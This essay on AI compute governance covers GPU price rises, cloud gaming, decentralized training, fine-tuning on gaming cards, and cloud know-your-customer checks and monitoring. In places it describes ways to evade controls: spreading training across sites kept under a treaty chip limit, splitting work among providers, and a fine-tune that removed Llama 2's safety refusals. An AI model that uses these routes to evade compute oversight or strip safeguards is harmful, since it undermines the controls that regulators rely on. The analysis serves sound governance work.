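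Local GPUs became much more expensive during 2026. TechSpot (2026) tracks the lowest price of each card in ten countries and recorded an average rise of 15% between July and August. In the United States, the RTX 5080 then cost $1,550, up from $999 at launch, and the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, cost $4,900, up from $1,999. In early November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported an increase of 35% in three months. Even the basic RTX 5050 had risen from $310 to $420 in the United States within a month.

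The main cause seems to be a memory shortage. Wccftech's *Global GPU Prices Grew* (2026) attributes a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which graphics cards also need, to the AI boom. TechSpot's August figures fit this explanation fairly well, since price increases were generally larger for cards with more memory. Nvidia's 8-gigabyte cards cost roughly $120 to $150 more than at launch, a 12-gigabyte card cost $250 more, and two 16-gigabyte cards cost about $300 more. The RTX 5080 doesn't fit, since it also has 16 gigabytes but had risen by $550. TechSpot thinks buyers now want the RTX 5090 largely for AI.

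Prices may rise further. Leong (2026) reported in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* that Nvidia was expected to raise its recommended prices by up to $500, though Nvidia had not confirmed this. AI companies' demand for memory is therefore already pushing people away from local GPUs, even though no government has restricted them.

Streaming companies need memory too, and their prices and terms also got worse. In November, Microsoft replaced unlimited streaming on Game Pass, its games subscription, with limits of 15, 10 or 5 hours a month, depending on the plan (Scarr, 2026, *XBOX Ends Unlimited Game Pass Cloud Gaming, Caps Ultimate at 15 Hours*). Microsoft said the limits would let it keep offering the service while investing in its reliability (GamingBolt, 2026, *Xbox Caps Cloud Gaming on Game Pass in November*). A source quoted in GamesBeat's *Microsoft introduces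 time limits and usage-based pricing for Xbox cloud gaming service* blamed the high and rising cost of cloud capacity. Boosteroid, a smaller competitor, kept monthly playing time unlimited but raised prices for new subscribers (Scarr, 2026, *Boosteroid to Raise Prices September 15 but Keep Monthly Playtime Unlimited*).

### Renting or buying

Renting is still much cheaper for most players. *GeForce Now* (Ernicke) reports that Nvidia's summer sale took 35% off annual GeForce NOW plans, and *NVIDIA GeForce NOW Summer Sale Slashes Annual Plan Prices* (Lilly, 2026) puts the largest saving at $70, so the top plan normally costs about $200 a year. In Germany the middle plan costs €109.99 a year, according to *GeForce Now Preise 2026* (Silbereis, 2026). Dividing a card's price by the yearly rent gives the number of years that renting stays cheaper. The table uses TechSpot's August prices for the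 cards, and the engineer's figures are assumptions.

| User | Cost of buying | Cost of renting | Renting stays cheaper for |
|---|---|---|---|
| American player who wants an RTX 5080 | $1,550 | About $200 a year | Nearly 8 years |
| German player who is content with an RTX 5060 | €370 | €109.99 a year | 3 years and 4 months |
| Engineer who works 2,000 hours a year | $4,000 for a workstation | $2,000 a year, at $1 an hour | 2 years |

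If the RTX 5080 has followed the average since August, it now costs about $1,800, and the American player could rent for nine years for the same money. This comparison leaves out the card's resale value and the cost of electricity to run it. The card's owner can also use it for other things. GeForce NOW limits customers to 100 hours a month, and Cloud Dosage's *Xbox Game Pass Has Hit a Wall on Consoles* (2026) argues that no company can afford to offer unlimited streaming. Occasional players can pay by the hour. Gamereactor's *Xbox opens cloud gaming to non-subscribers* (2026) lists Microsoft's introductory prices, which work out to 24 to 40 cents an hour, although customers must already own the games or choose free ones.

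Players can rent GPUs cheaply because they share them. With 150 GPUs for 1,000 subscribers, each GPU brings in about $1,330 a year. An engineer using a remote workstation occupies it for the whole working day, so the provider can't share it among many customers and has to charge more. Remote workstations make more sense for a firm that needs powerful machines for a two-month project than for one that needs them all year.

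AI customers pay far more than gamers. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, a rented Nvidia B300 brings in $1,330 in about eight days. The B300 also costs many times as much as a gaming GPU, but a company with limited space, electricity and memory may well use them for AI.

### How many people have switched

For some fifteen years, people have predicted that cloud gaming would soon replace the gaming computer. OnLive opened in 2010 and closed in 2015. Google launched Stadia in November 2019, but it attracted fewer users than Google expected, so in September 2022 Google announced that it would close the service, and it did so the following January. Stadia's customers bought games that ran only on Google's servers, so they would have lost their purchases if Google hadn't refunded them. Stadia's failure is weak evidence against the technology, since many players disliked having to rebuy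 games they already owned elsewhere. But it gave people a good reason to hesitate before relying on another service.

The services that remain are growing. Game Pass subscribers streamed 45% more hours than a year earlier, according to a Microsoft post quoted in Windows Central's *Xbox cloud gaming is up 45%*. Microsoft had just opened streaming to cheaper plans, which probably explains part of the increase. Amazon, which runs the Luna service, says this is "cloud gaming's moment" because hardware is getting so expensive (Scarr, 2026, *Amazon Says ‘This Is Cloud Gaming’s Moment’*). Amazon has a service to sell, but the price comparison above supports its claim.

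Most players still seem to use streaming as an extra. Microsoft expected its new streaming limits to affect only 4% of Game Pass subscribers, which shows that very few subscribers stream enough to do without a console or a gaming computer. GamesBeat takes the figure as a sign that few people stream, but somebody who streams for four hours a month would never reach the limit.

Cloud CAD has also found customers without displacing installed programs. PTC bought the cloud CAD company Onshape for about $470 million in 2019, but most engineering firms still design on their own workstations with programs such as SolidWorks. They have years of files in those programs' formats and staff who know the software. Even if these firms all switched to Onshape, they would still need local GPUs, because Onshape draws its models on the user's GPU.

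### What customers can run on the shared chips

If ten million players gave up their own RTX 5080s for a streaming service, the service would need 1.5 million GPUs at the same 15% peak. An RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, so on paper the total computing power would fall from the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s to about 340,000. A government would have far fewer chips to worry about, but they would be together in datacenters, where their owner could use thousands of them for AI every night. They would lack the fast links of a proper AI cluster, so they would be poorly suited to training a leading model, but they would still be suitable for training small models or running any model that fits on a single card.

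The players themselves could do none of this. A GeForce NOW customer chooses a game from a catalogue, and the service starts it on a machine that the customer otherwise can't control. WinFuture's *Nvidia GeForce Now* lists a report of a user who got past this restriction and reached the hidden Windows desktop, but the 100-hour limit would still restrict someone who did that. At 40% of its rated speed, an RTX 5080 performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 100 hours, so about 300 such accounts would need a month to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start to require approval for a training run.

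Designers are harder to restrict in this way because many design programs include a general programming language. Onshape lets customers script their own features only in a language for describing shapes, which would be impractical for training an AI model, but Blender, a 3D graphics program, includes Python, the language most AI developers use. A provider could offer a workstation that runs only approved software, as many employers do with office computers, but approving Blender would mean either approving Python too or removing a feature that studios rely on. Scientists and simulation engineers often write all their own code and need a general-purpose machine, so oversight of them depends on whether the provider can recognize AI work.

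Gaming is therefore the consumer GPU use that would be easiest to move to the cloud in a way that helps AI controls. Streaming completely replaces the player's GPU, the service can lock down its machines without spoiling the game, and most players would save money, though competitive players and those with poor connections would be worse off. By contrast, moving photo editing into the browser leaves the GPU in the user's computer, and moving professionals to rented workstations could give more people access to good AI hardware.

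## How much AI work can be done on hardware that stays local?

Moving games into datacenters would take millions of powerful GPUs out of people's homes, but it would help AI controls only if people could do dangerous AI work on those GPUs. Nobody can train a leading model from scratch on a home computer. However, a person with one good gaming card can adapt a finished model to a new purpose in a few hours, or download one and run it.

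### A gaming card and an AI chip

The table compares the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, with the H100 and the B200, which belongs to the generation Chinese companies have been renting abroad.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 6,700 | About 15,800 | About 36,000 |
| Training speed, in trillions of operations per second | 210 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB |
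| Memory bandwidth, per second | 1.8 TB | 3.4 TB | 8 TB |
| Links to other chips, per second | 0.13 TB | 0.9 TB | 1.8 TB |
| Price | $4,900 | $30,000 to $40,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 |

The gaming card's price is TechSpot's for August 2026, and the B200's is the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2024.

By TPP the B200 is about five times as fast as the gaming card, but in training it is almost eleven times as fast. AI training usually keeps its running totals at 32 bits, because rounding errors build up over thousands of additions, and Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed when they do this. IAPS describes such limits as artificial restrictions that encourage companies to buy the more expensive chips.

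Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its circuits, can matter as much as how fast the chip does arithmetic. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and the think tank IFP says this makes it better at running models.

The size of the gap matters to anyone who wants to ban AI chips but spare home computers. The draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came with a comparison between H100s and ordinary computer processors, which made the gap look enormous. A reader objected that gaming GPUs were the right comparison, since a ban would affect them first. A contributor to the treaty replied that an H100 was not a thousand times better than a top gaming GPU, and probably not even ten times. The table supports the contributor's estimate for the H100.

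The contributor still thought it was worth comparing ordinary computers, because the world could do without the best gaming cards but not without laptops. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a future technical body. The contributor expected that definition to cover the desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI, which are often within a factor of three of Nvidia's datacenter chips.

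MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* quotes the agreement's definition of the chip clusters covered by its limit of 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast enough links connect them, or if they work on the same job. The limit equals 38 RTX 5090s by TPP, or 76 by training speed. A household with one gaming card is far below the limit, but an animation studio with 80 in one room could be above it if the technical body decided to count them.

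Any such definition has to work for unusual designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's chip. The chip has no separate memory modules, so its memory bandwidth is zero by the usual measure, but it moves data at 150 terabytes per second, many times faster than a B200.

### Why linked gaming cards train slowly

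Memory is the first obstacle to training on a gaming card. Training takes about 16 bytes for each weight, to hold the weight, the latest correction to it, and a record of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 35 RTX 5090s or six B200s. Intermediate results need additional memory.

Suppose each of many sites has enough cards to hold the whole model. Each site calculates corrections to the weights from different text, and then the sites average their corrections to keep every copy the same. At 16 bits per weight, the corrections for this model total 140 gigabytes. An H100 can send that much to a neighboring card in about a third of a second, but a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second takes more than five hours.

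Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over the internet. Each exchange of data between machines would take about eight days, and training would need about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to exchange much less data. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, which has each site train alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging corrections with the others. This cuts the traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. Developers can also round the corrections to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest ones and save the rest for a later exchange.

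Another approach gives each machine only some of the model's layers, so that a card with little memory can take part. The machines pass intermediate results along a chain. Large models suit this approach better than small ones, because doubling the width of the layers quadruples the calculation but only doubles the data that passes between machines.

These methods waste some computing power, and the waste grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, training with DiLoCo at eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a single datacenter:

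1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

### A warehouse full of gaming cards

Someone who bought gaming cards and put them in one building would avoid the slow home connections. US export rules restrict gaming cards less than AI chips, so IAPS studied how far Chinese organizations could get this way. Its study, which predates the release of GPT-5, reported that resellers were stockpiling gaming cards and that Chinese workshops were already fitting them with larger memory chips.

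The study simulated three scenarios up to 2035: cautious legal buying, massive legal buying, and buying under stricter enforcement. A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or even millions, within ten years. Stricter enforcement could cut the number to about a third. IAPS estimated that AI chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. The stockpile could reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use.

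But IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips China makes itself. It concluded that Chinese organizations would have little reason to make the effort if China's own chip industry did well. It advised the US government to keep the legal distinction between gaming and datacenter chips for now, because chipmakers can design around any precise technical definition. It also advised the government to refuse license exceptions for future gaming cards that are well suited to AI.

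Price changes have since weakened the case for stockpiling gaming cards. IAPS had found that they gave three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as datacenter chips. At $4,900, an RTX 5090 costs about $23 for each trillion operations per second of training speed. A B200 priced below $52,000 costs less for the same speed.

A stockpile on this scale would also be hard to hide. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so a million of them would need 575 megawatts before cooling, nearly twice as much as xAI's Colossus needed in March 2025. Inspectors could find such a building as they could any other large datacenter. A government worried about stockpiles therefore has reason to watch bulk purchases of gaming cards, but little reason to confiscate cards from individual players.

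### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways to train a model across several sites. In distributed training, one company links its own datacenters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute chips. Distributed training is not a major problem for inspectors because the sites are still large, but decentralized training could be, since each site may be small.

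The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, this way in 2024. The training run used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants, each with eight B200s, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text). More than 70 took part over the whole run, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026). The participants exchanged only the most important corrections, and 0G, a competitor, says this reduced the traffic by a factor of 146.

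Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about the same as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark compares Covenant-72B's quality to that of models from 2023 or 2024.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total was roughly:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B therefore took about 0.1% as much, which matches the figure Alexander gave in July 2026 for the largest successful decentralized run.

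In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that his start-up, Macrocosmos, has since trained a larger model, with 100 billion weights, on single A100s, the generation before the H100. Each chip held one of 16 groups of layers, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent datacenter. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* adds that the run used 48 A100s in five American datacenters and calls it the largest ever announced, although 0G claims 107 billion weights for its own method. Cruz describes Orion-100B as an early run. At the reported efficiency, 48 A100s would need more than eight years to train a model of that size on two trillion tokens, a normal amount. The experiment shows that the method is fast, but it hasn't produced a model to rival Covenant-72B.

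Covenant-72B and Orion-100B both ran on AI chips, so they are weak evidence about gaming cards. They matter more for the treaty limit of 16 H100s. Eight B200s slightly exceed that limit, but a developer could put seven at each of many sites and train over the internet. MIRI calls this "a sort of loophole". The treaty's definition does cover chips that work on the same job, but an inspector who found one site would see a legal number of chips. At 40% of their rated speed, such sites would need about 2,500 site-years to match Grok 4's training run, even if splitting the work wasted no computing power. If the waste grows as Epoch AI's figures suggest, finishing in a year would take about 17,000 sites. It would be hard to keep that many secret, but smaller runs would need far fewer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that regulators must design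 their rules to detect such networks.

Decentralized runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can get enough chips. Six of the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised a combined $146 million or so by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest run on Epoch AI's December 2025 list, so growth may already be slowing.

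The best precedent for pooling home computers is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' machines simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. Protein simulations split into independent pieces, though, so the volunteers' computers hardly had to exchange any data.

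Some AI training now works in a similar way. To teach a model to reason, developers have it attempt many problems, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to favor the good ones. Separate machines can make the attempts, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributed machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way, and the machines making attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the weights. If developers spend more of their computing power on this kind of training, slow connections between scattered machines will limit training less.

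### Plan A's estimate for phones and computers

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. As Alexander presents it, the estimate refers to today's devices and assumes that the technical problems of linking them have been solved. He thinks the Chinese government could just about enlist that many machines, but not in secret.

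The estimate seems to allow for a lot of waste. The world has perhaps seven billion phones and computers, so 5 to 10% is 350 to 700 million. To match Grok 4's training run in 100 days, 500 million devices would each have to perform about 0.12 trillion operations per second. A recent phone's graphics chip can in theory perform more than a trillion.

An average over all devices also hides the small number of powerful ones. At 40% of their rated training speed, about 700,000 RTX 5090s could perform the same run in 100 days if splitting the work didn't slow it down. With Epoch AI's penalty for extra sites, the number rises to about 18 million. Nobody has tested that penalty on nearly that many machines, and one card couldn't hold a model this large. Still, 18 million is less than 0.3% of the world's devices. A government watching for a home-based project would do better to look at top gaming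 cards than at phones.

If consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A's fallback would be to cap production of ordinary consumer chips or redesign them so that they can't train AI. Companies could make as many of the redesigned chips as they liked. Alexander expects any tax to last only until the redesigned chips are ready.

At current rates, he dates that doubling to the mid-2030s, which implies growth of about 8% a year. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that AI chips' total computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

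### Making a graphics chip bad at AI

Alexander's readers disagreed about whether chipmakers could build the redesigned chips, since graphics and AI both rely on multiplying matrices. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten believed that games multiply blocks of 4 × 4 × 16 numbers while an H100 handles 16 × 16 × 16, but didn't know whether this difference would stop anyone from running AI on gaming chips. In any case, programs build large multiplications out of small ones.

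Nvidia's limits on gaming cards are better evidence. Its limit on Ethereum mining failed within about fifteen months, even though mining was an easy target. Every miner ran the same calculation, with a recognizable pattern of memory use, whereas AI programs vary much more.

Nvidia had also disabled direct transfers between RTX 4090s in its driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. In 2024 the start-up tiny corp published a modified driver that re-enabled them. Limits in the hardware have lasted longer. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no connector for Nvidia's fast links, and software can't add one. Nobody has publicly undone the half-speed arithmetic either. Less memory is a weaker barrier, as the workshops in the IAPS study show.

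Chipmakers can make a good gaming card that is bad at training large models, because that training needs fast links between cards and games don't. It is much harder to stop a good gaming card from running small models well, because a small model needs only one card and uses the same memory and arithmetic as graphics.

### Adapting a finished model

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model by training it a little more on new examples. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues published a method that let them fine-tune a model with 33 billion weights in less than 12 hours on a single gaming card with 24 GB of memory. They compressed the original weights to 4 bits each, kept them fixed during training, and trained only a small set of extra weights.

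Fine-tuning a model of this size on ten million tokens, several dozen books' worth of text, takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would require approval only for runs at least 5,000 times larger. Any limit low enough to cover fine-tuning would apply to an enormous number of ordinary computers.

Most people fine-tune models for harmless reasons, such as teaching them a company's writing style, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to make a version of Llama 2 answer harmful requests that Meta had trained it to refuse, and the model kept its general abilities. Fine-tuning at this scale mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has, so the danger depends on how capable the published model was.

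### Running a model at home

A model that runs on one card doesn't need links to other chips. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes 16 GB, so it fits on an RTX 5090 with memory to spare. The card has to read all the weights for every token it produces. At 1.8 terabytes per second, it can do this about 110 times a second, which is faster than people read.

Such a model can write and correct code, translate, and answer questions about private documents without an internet connection. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single RTX 5090 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that gap still held, today's home models would match the leading models of December 2025 to June 2026. The gap is probably wider now, and 12 to 18 months seems a safer guess. In July 2026 Alexander expected the best open-weight models of any size to need another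 6 to 12 months to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and the best open-weight models have grown too large for one card. Small models also tend to do better on tests than on long practical tasks.

Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion weights, which take up about 375 GB of memory at 4 bits each. Fitting the model on RTX 5090s would require twelve of them, at a total of about $59,000 in August prices. But in 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for about $9,500, which could hold the whole model, though it would run it more slowly than the gaming cards. The computer's total processing performance (TPP) is far below that of an RTX 5090, so a limit based on TPP would restrict the gaming card but not the Apple computer, even though the Apple computer can run a larger model.

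Home hardware adds up to a lot of computing power. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, estimates that idle laptops and other local devices could add 30 to 40% to the computing power the United States has for running models. The group recommends using these devices alongside datacenters and mainly considers single questions, which suit small models. The market for home machines seems weak so far. One of Alexander's readers found that renting out an RTX 4070 for AI work would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity.

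A home computer can run only a few copies of a capable model at a useful speed, while a datacenter can run a huge number. Automating a research laboratory would require a datacenter, but a single copy on a home computer might be enough to help someone with a cyberattack, and no provider would be monitoring how it was used.

This makes running models the strongest reason to worry about local hardware. But restricting gaming cards would do little to limit local use, since laptops and desktops without such cards can also run useful models. Governments can intervene more effectively earlier, when a company trains the model. Alexander says the most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies spend that money in datacenters. Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but would not involve searching anyone's computer for old ones.

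### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. Other estimates suggest faster progress. The gains may be smaller on small machines, however, because some improvements work only at large scale.

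The table shows how long it would take before someone could train a model as good as Grok 4 within a year on a single gaming card, or on the 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored. It assumes that chips run at 40% of their rated training speed. It also assumes that cards at the RTX 5090's price improve in line with Alexander's figure for the cost of computing, which falls 30% a year. At the start, one card would need about 189,000 years and 16 H100s about 2,500. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the calculation for the gaming card is:

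log(189,000) ÷ log(3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 8.3 years

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | One gaming card | Sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 16 years | 19 years |
| 3 times | 8 years | 7 years |
| 6 times | 6 years | 4 years |

The projection counts only arithmetic, so a gaming card that is fast enough might still have too little memory. It also assumes that computing gets cheaper, but card prices have recently risen. With gains of threefold a year, a model that takes ten times as much computing as Grok 4 would add about a year and a half for the gaming card and two years for the H100s. But even large errors in the starting figures would move the dates by only a few years, because the gains compound.

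Whether this matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. One of Alexander's readers argued that datacenters would benefit from the same algorithms, so their models would always be far ahead of anything people could train at home. That is reassuring if the danger comes from having the world's most capable AI, as it would for a country seeking military dominance. It is less reassuring if the danger is a model that can help design a biological weapon, because that model would still be able to help after a datacenter trained a better one.

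## Can a cloud provider tell what its customers are computing?

For now, the largest training runs need datacenters, though better algorithms may eventually make powerful models practical on home computers. A government that wants to monitor those runs depends on the datacenter's operator to find out who is renting the chips and what kind of work they are doing. When customers run their own code on rented machines, the operator has to infer this from identity checks and outside measurements.

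### Identity checks for the largest customers

Banks must establish who a customer is before opening an account, a duty known as know your customer (KYC). US cloud companies have no such general duty. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked what information they collected from customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarizes the replies, which described no common practice beyond collecting an email address and a payment method.

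Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed stricter checks for a small number of very large customers. Their scheme works like this:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first about the number used to train GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into operations. It gets a warning when a customer reaches 50% of the threshold and another at 80%.
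3. The provider collects the company's registration papers, tax number and list of directors, and the identity details of the people who ultimately own it. It checks these against government registers. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.
4. The customer explains in general terms what the computing is for, and the provider looks into anyone to whom the customer rents it on.
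5. The provider watches for use that doesn't fit the explanation, such as signs of training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model.
6. The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include a place on a US sanctions or export list, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

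Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer with 2,300 Blackwell chips, the number INF Tech rented in Indonesia, running at 40% of their rated speed would reach that total in about 112 days. The provider would get its warnings on about days 56 and 89.

The total includes all of a customer's computing, so a company that only runs a chatbot could also reach the threshold. This matters little, because the customer would face an identity check, not a ban. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which already wants to know who will pay.

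The history of bank reporting rules gives reason for caution about enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators barely enforced these rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Checks against financial crime cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme covering a few dozen AI developers would cost far less, but it would need a regulator willing to fine cloud providers as large as Amazon or Microsoft.

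### Owners and resellers

It may be hard to tell from a company's name who controls it. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies. Someone who owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer indirectly owns 30% of the customer, so that person is a beneficial owner. Five investors with 20% each would not qualify through ownership, but any of them who ran the company would qualify through control.

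Egan and Heim hoped that a US reporting requirement due to start in January 2024 would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. But Puplett (2026), in *The US KYC landscape just shifted*, reports that the Treasury has permanently ended the requirement for US persons and companies and will delete the data they filed. A cloud provider now has to get ownership information from the customer and find its own way to check it. These checks have become more important because the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

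Resellers rent computing capacity in bulk and rent it out again in smaller amounts, so the company that runs the datacenter may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Someone in the chain has to check the final user and pass the result back. The US rule proposed in January 2024 was meant to require this.

### The US rule that never took effect

Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the 2024 proposal applied only to foreign customers and covered all of them, however little computing they rented. American providers of raw computing capacity would have had to verify these customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have ordered providers to restrict accounts from a country or reseller with a record of such attacks,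 and could have exempted providers with good security programs.

The checks on individual foreign customers came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names. The reseller checks and the AI reports came from the 2023 executive order on AI.

Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop hackers, who already know how to get around them. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that the measures would be ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, expected the measures to harm users around the world who value the privacy of their personal and commercial data.

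The proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. In 2026, VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still treated the final rule as forthcoming. Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the original basis for the reseller checks and AI reports, but his own 2021 order could still support checks on foreign customers.

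### Remote users of chips sold to China

Some identity requirements did take effect in January 2026, as conditions on chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau. An exporter that wants the Bureau to consider its application case by case has to provide:

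- a description of how the buyer will check its customers, so that military, intelligence and weapons users can't get remote access
- a list of the intended remote customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there
- confirmation that a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone missing from the application, unless the Bureau agrees, and will not let barred users reach those models remotely

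The condition on weights covers finished models, which a provider can't take back by cutting off a customer. But the conditions rely heavily on the buyer. A Chinese cloud company has to keep out Chinese military and intelligence users, even though, as Heim and colleagues point out, a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when told to. The Bureau intends to check exporters' statements routinely, but inspecting a datacenter in China would need the Chinese government's cooperation. The list also covers only intended customers, and the published conditions set no schedule for updating it.

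### Customers who use several providers

A developer can divide its work between providers, at the same time or one after another, so that no provider sees all of it. Bank customers similarly split large deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must file a report. Providers can partly compensate by tracking how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. A customer that uses chips at the rate of a very large training run deserves attention even if it leaves after a month.

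Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split work among providers. Each new generation of leading models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread the next model over more than ten providers, and few companies have that much capacity to rent. The argument is much weaker for low thresholds. At the limit in the November rule, equal to about 760 H100s, many more companies could supply a share.

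If providers sent their records to a regulator or compared customers with one another, someone could add up the computing that a customer had split among them. American antitrust law may restrict comparisons between competitors, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise concerns. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It finds a match only if both companies have recorded the same identity, so its reliability depends on their ownership checks.

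*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that automatically report large-scale use to an oversight body. Such reports could show that two groups of chips were both busy, but linking both groups to one developer would still require knowing who had rented each.

### What a provider can measure

Cloud contracts generally stop providers from looking at a customer's code and data, except to keep the system running or to obey a legal order. Providers can still measure a good deal without looking at either. The table draws on an inventory that Heim and colleagues compiled in 2024 from privacy policies, other public information and conversations with companies.

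| Measurement | What it indicates | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and the links between them | Whether the customer could train a large model at all | Yes, from the order |
| Hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing |
| Traffic in and out of the datacenter | Whether outside users are connected | Yes |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and how steadily | Often |
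| Traffic between servers | Whether the chips share one job | Often |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Whether the load is steady or variable | Sometimes |
| Operations at each level of numerical precision | Whether the arithmetic is typical of AI | Rarely |
| Code, data and model weights | What the job actually is | No |

Providers have the most difficulty monitoring "bare-metal" rentals, in which the customer installs all the software, including the operating system. The provider still controls the network and the power supply, but it can't easily measure activity inside the chips.

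### Training, running a model and rendering

A large training run occupies thousands of chips at a nearly constant load for weeks. The chips exchange results in a regular pattern, and little data enters or leaves the datacenter. When a company runs a finished model for the public, questions arrive and answers leave all day, and the load rises and falls with the number of users.

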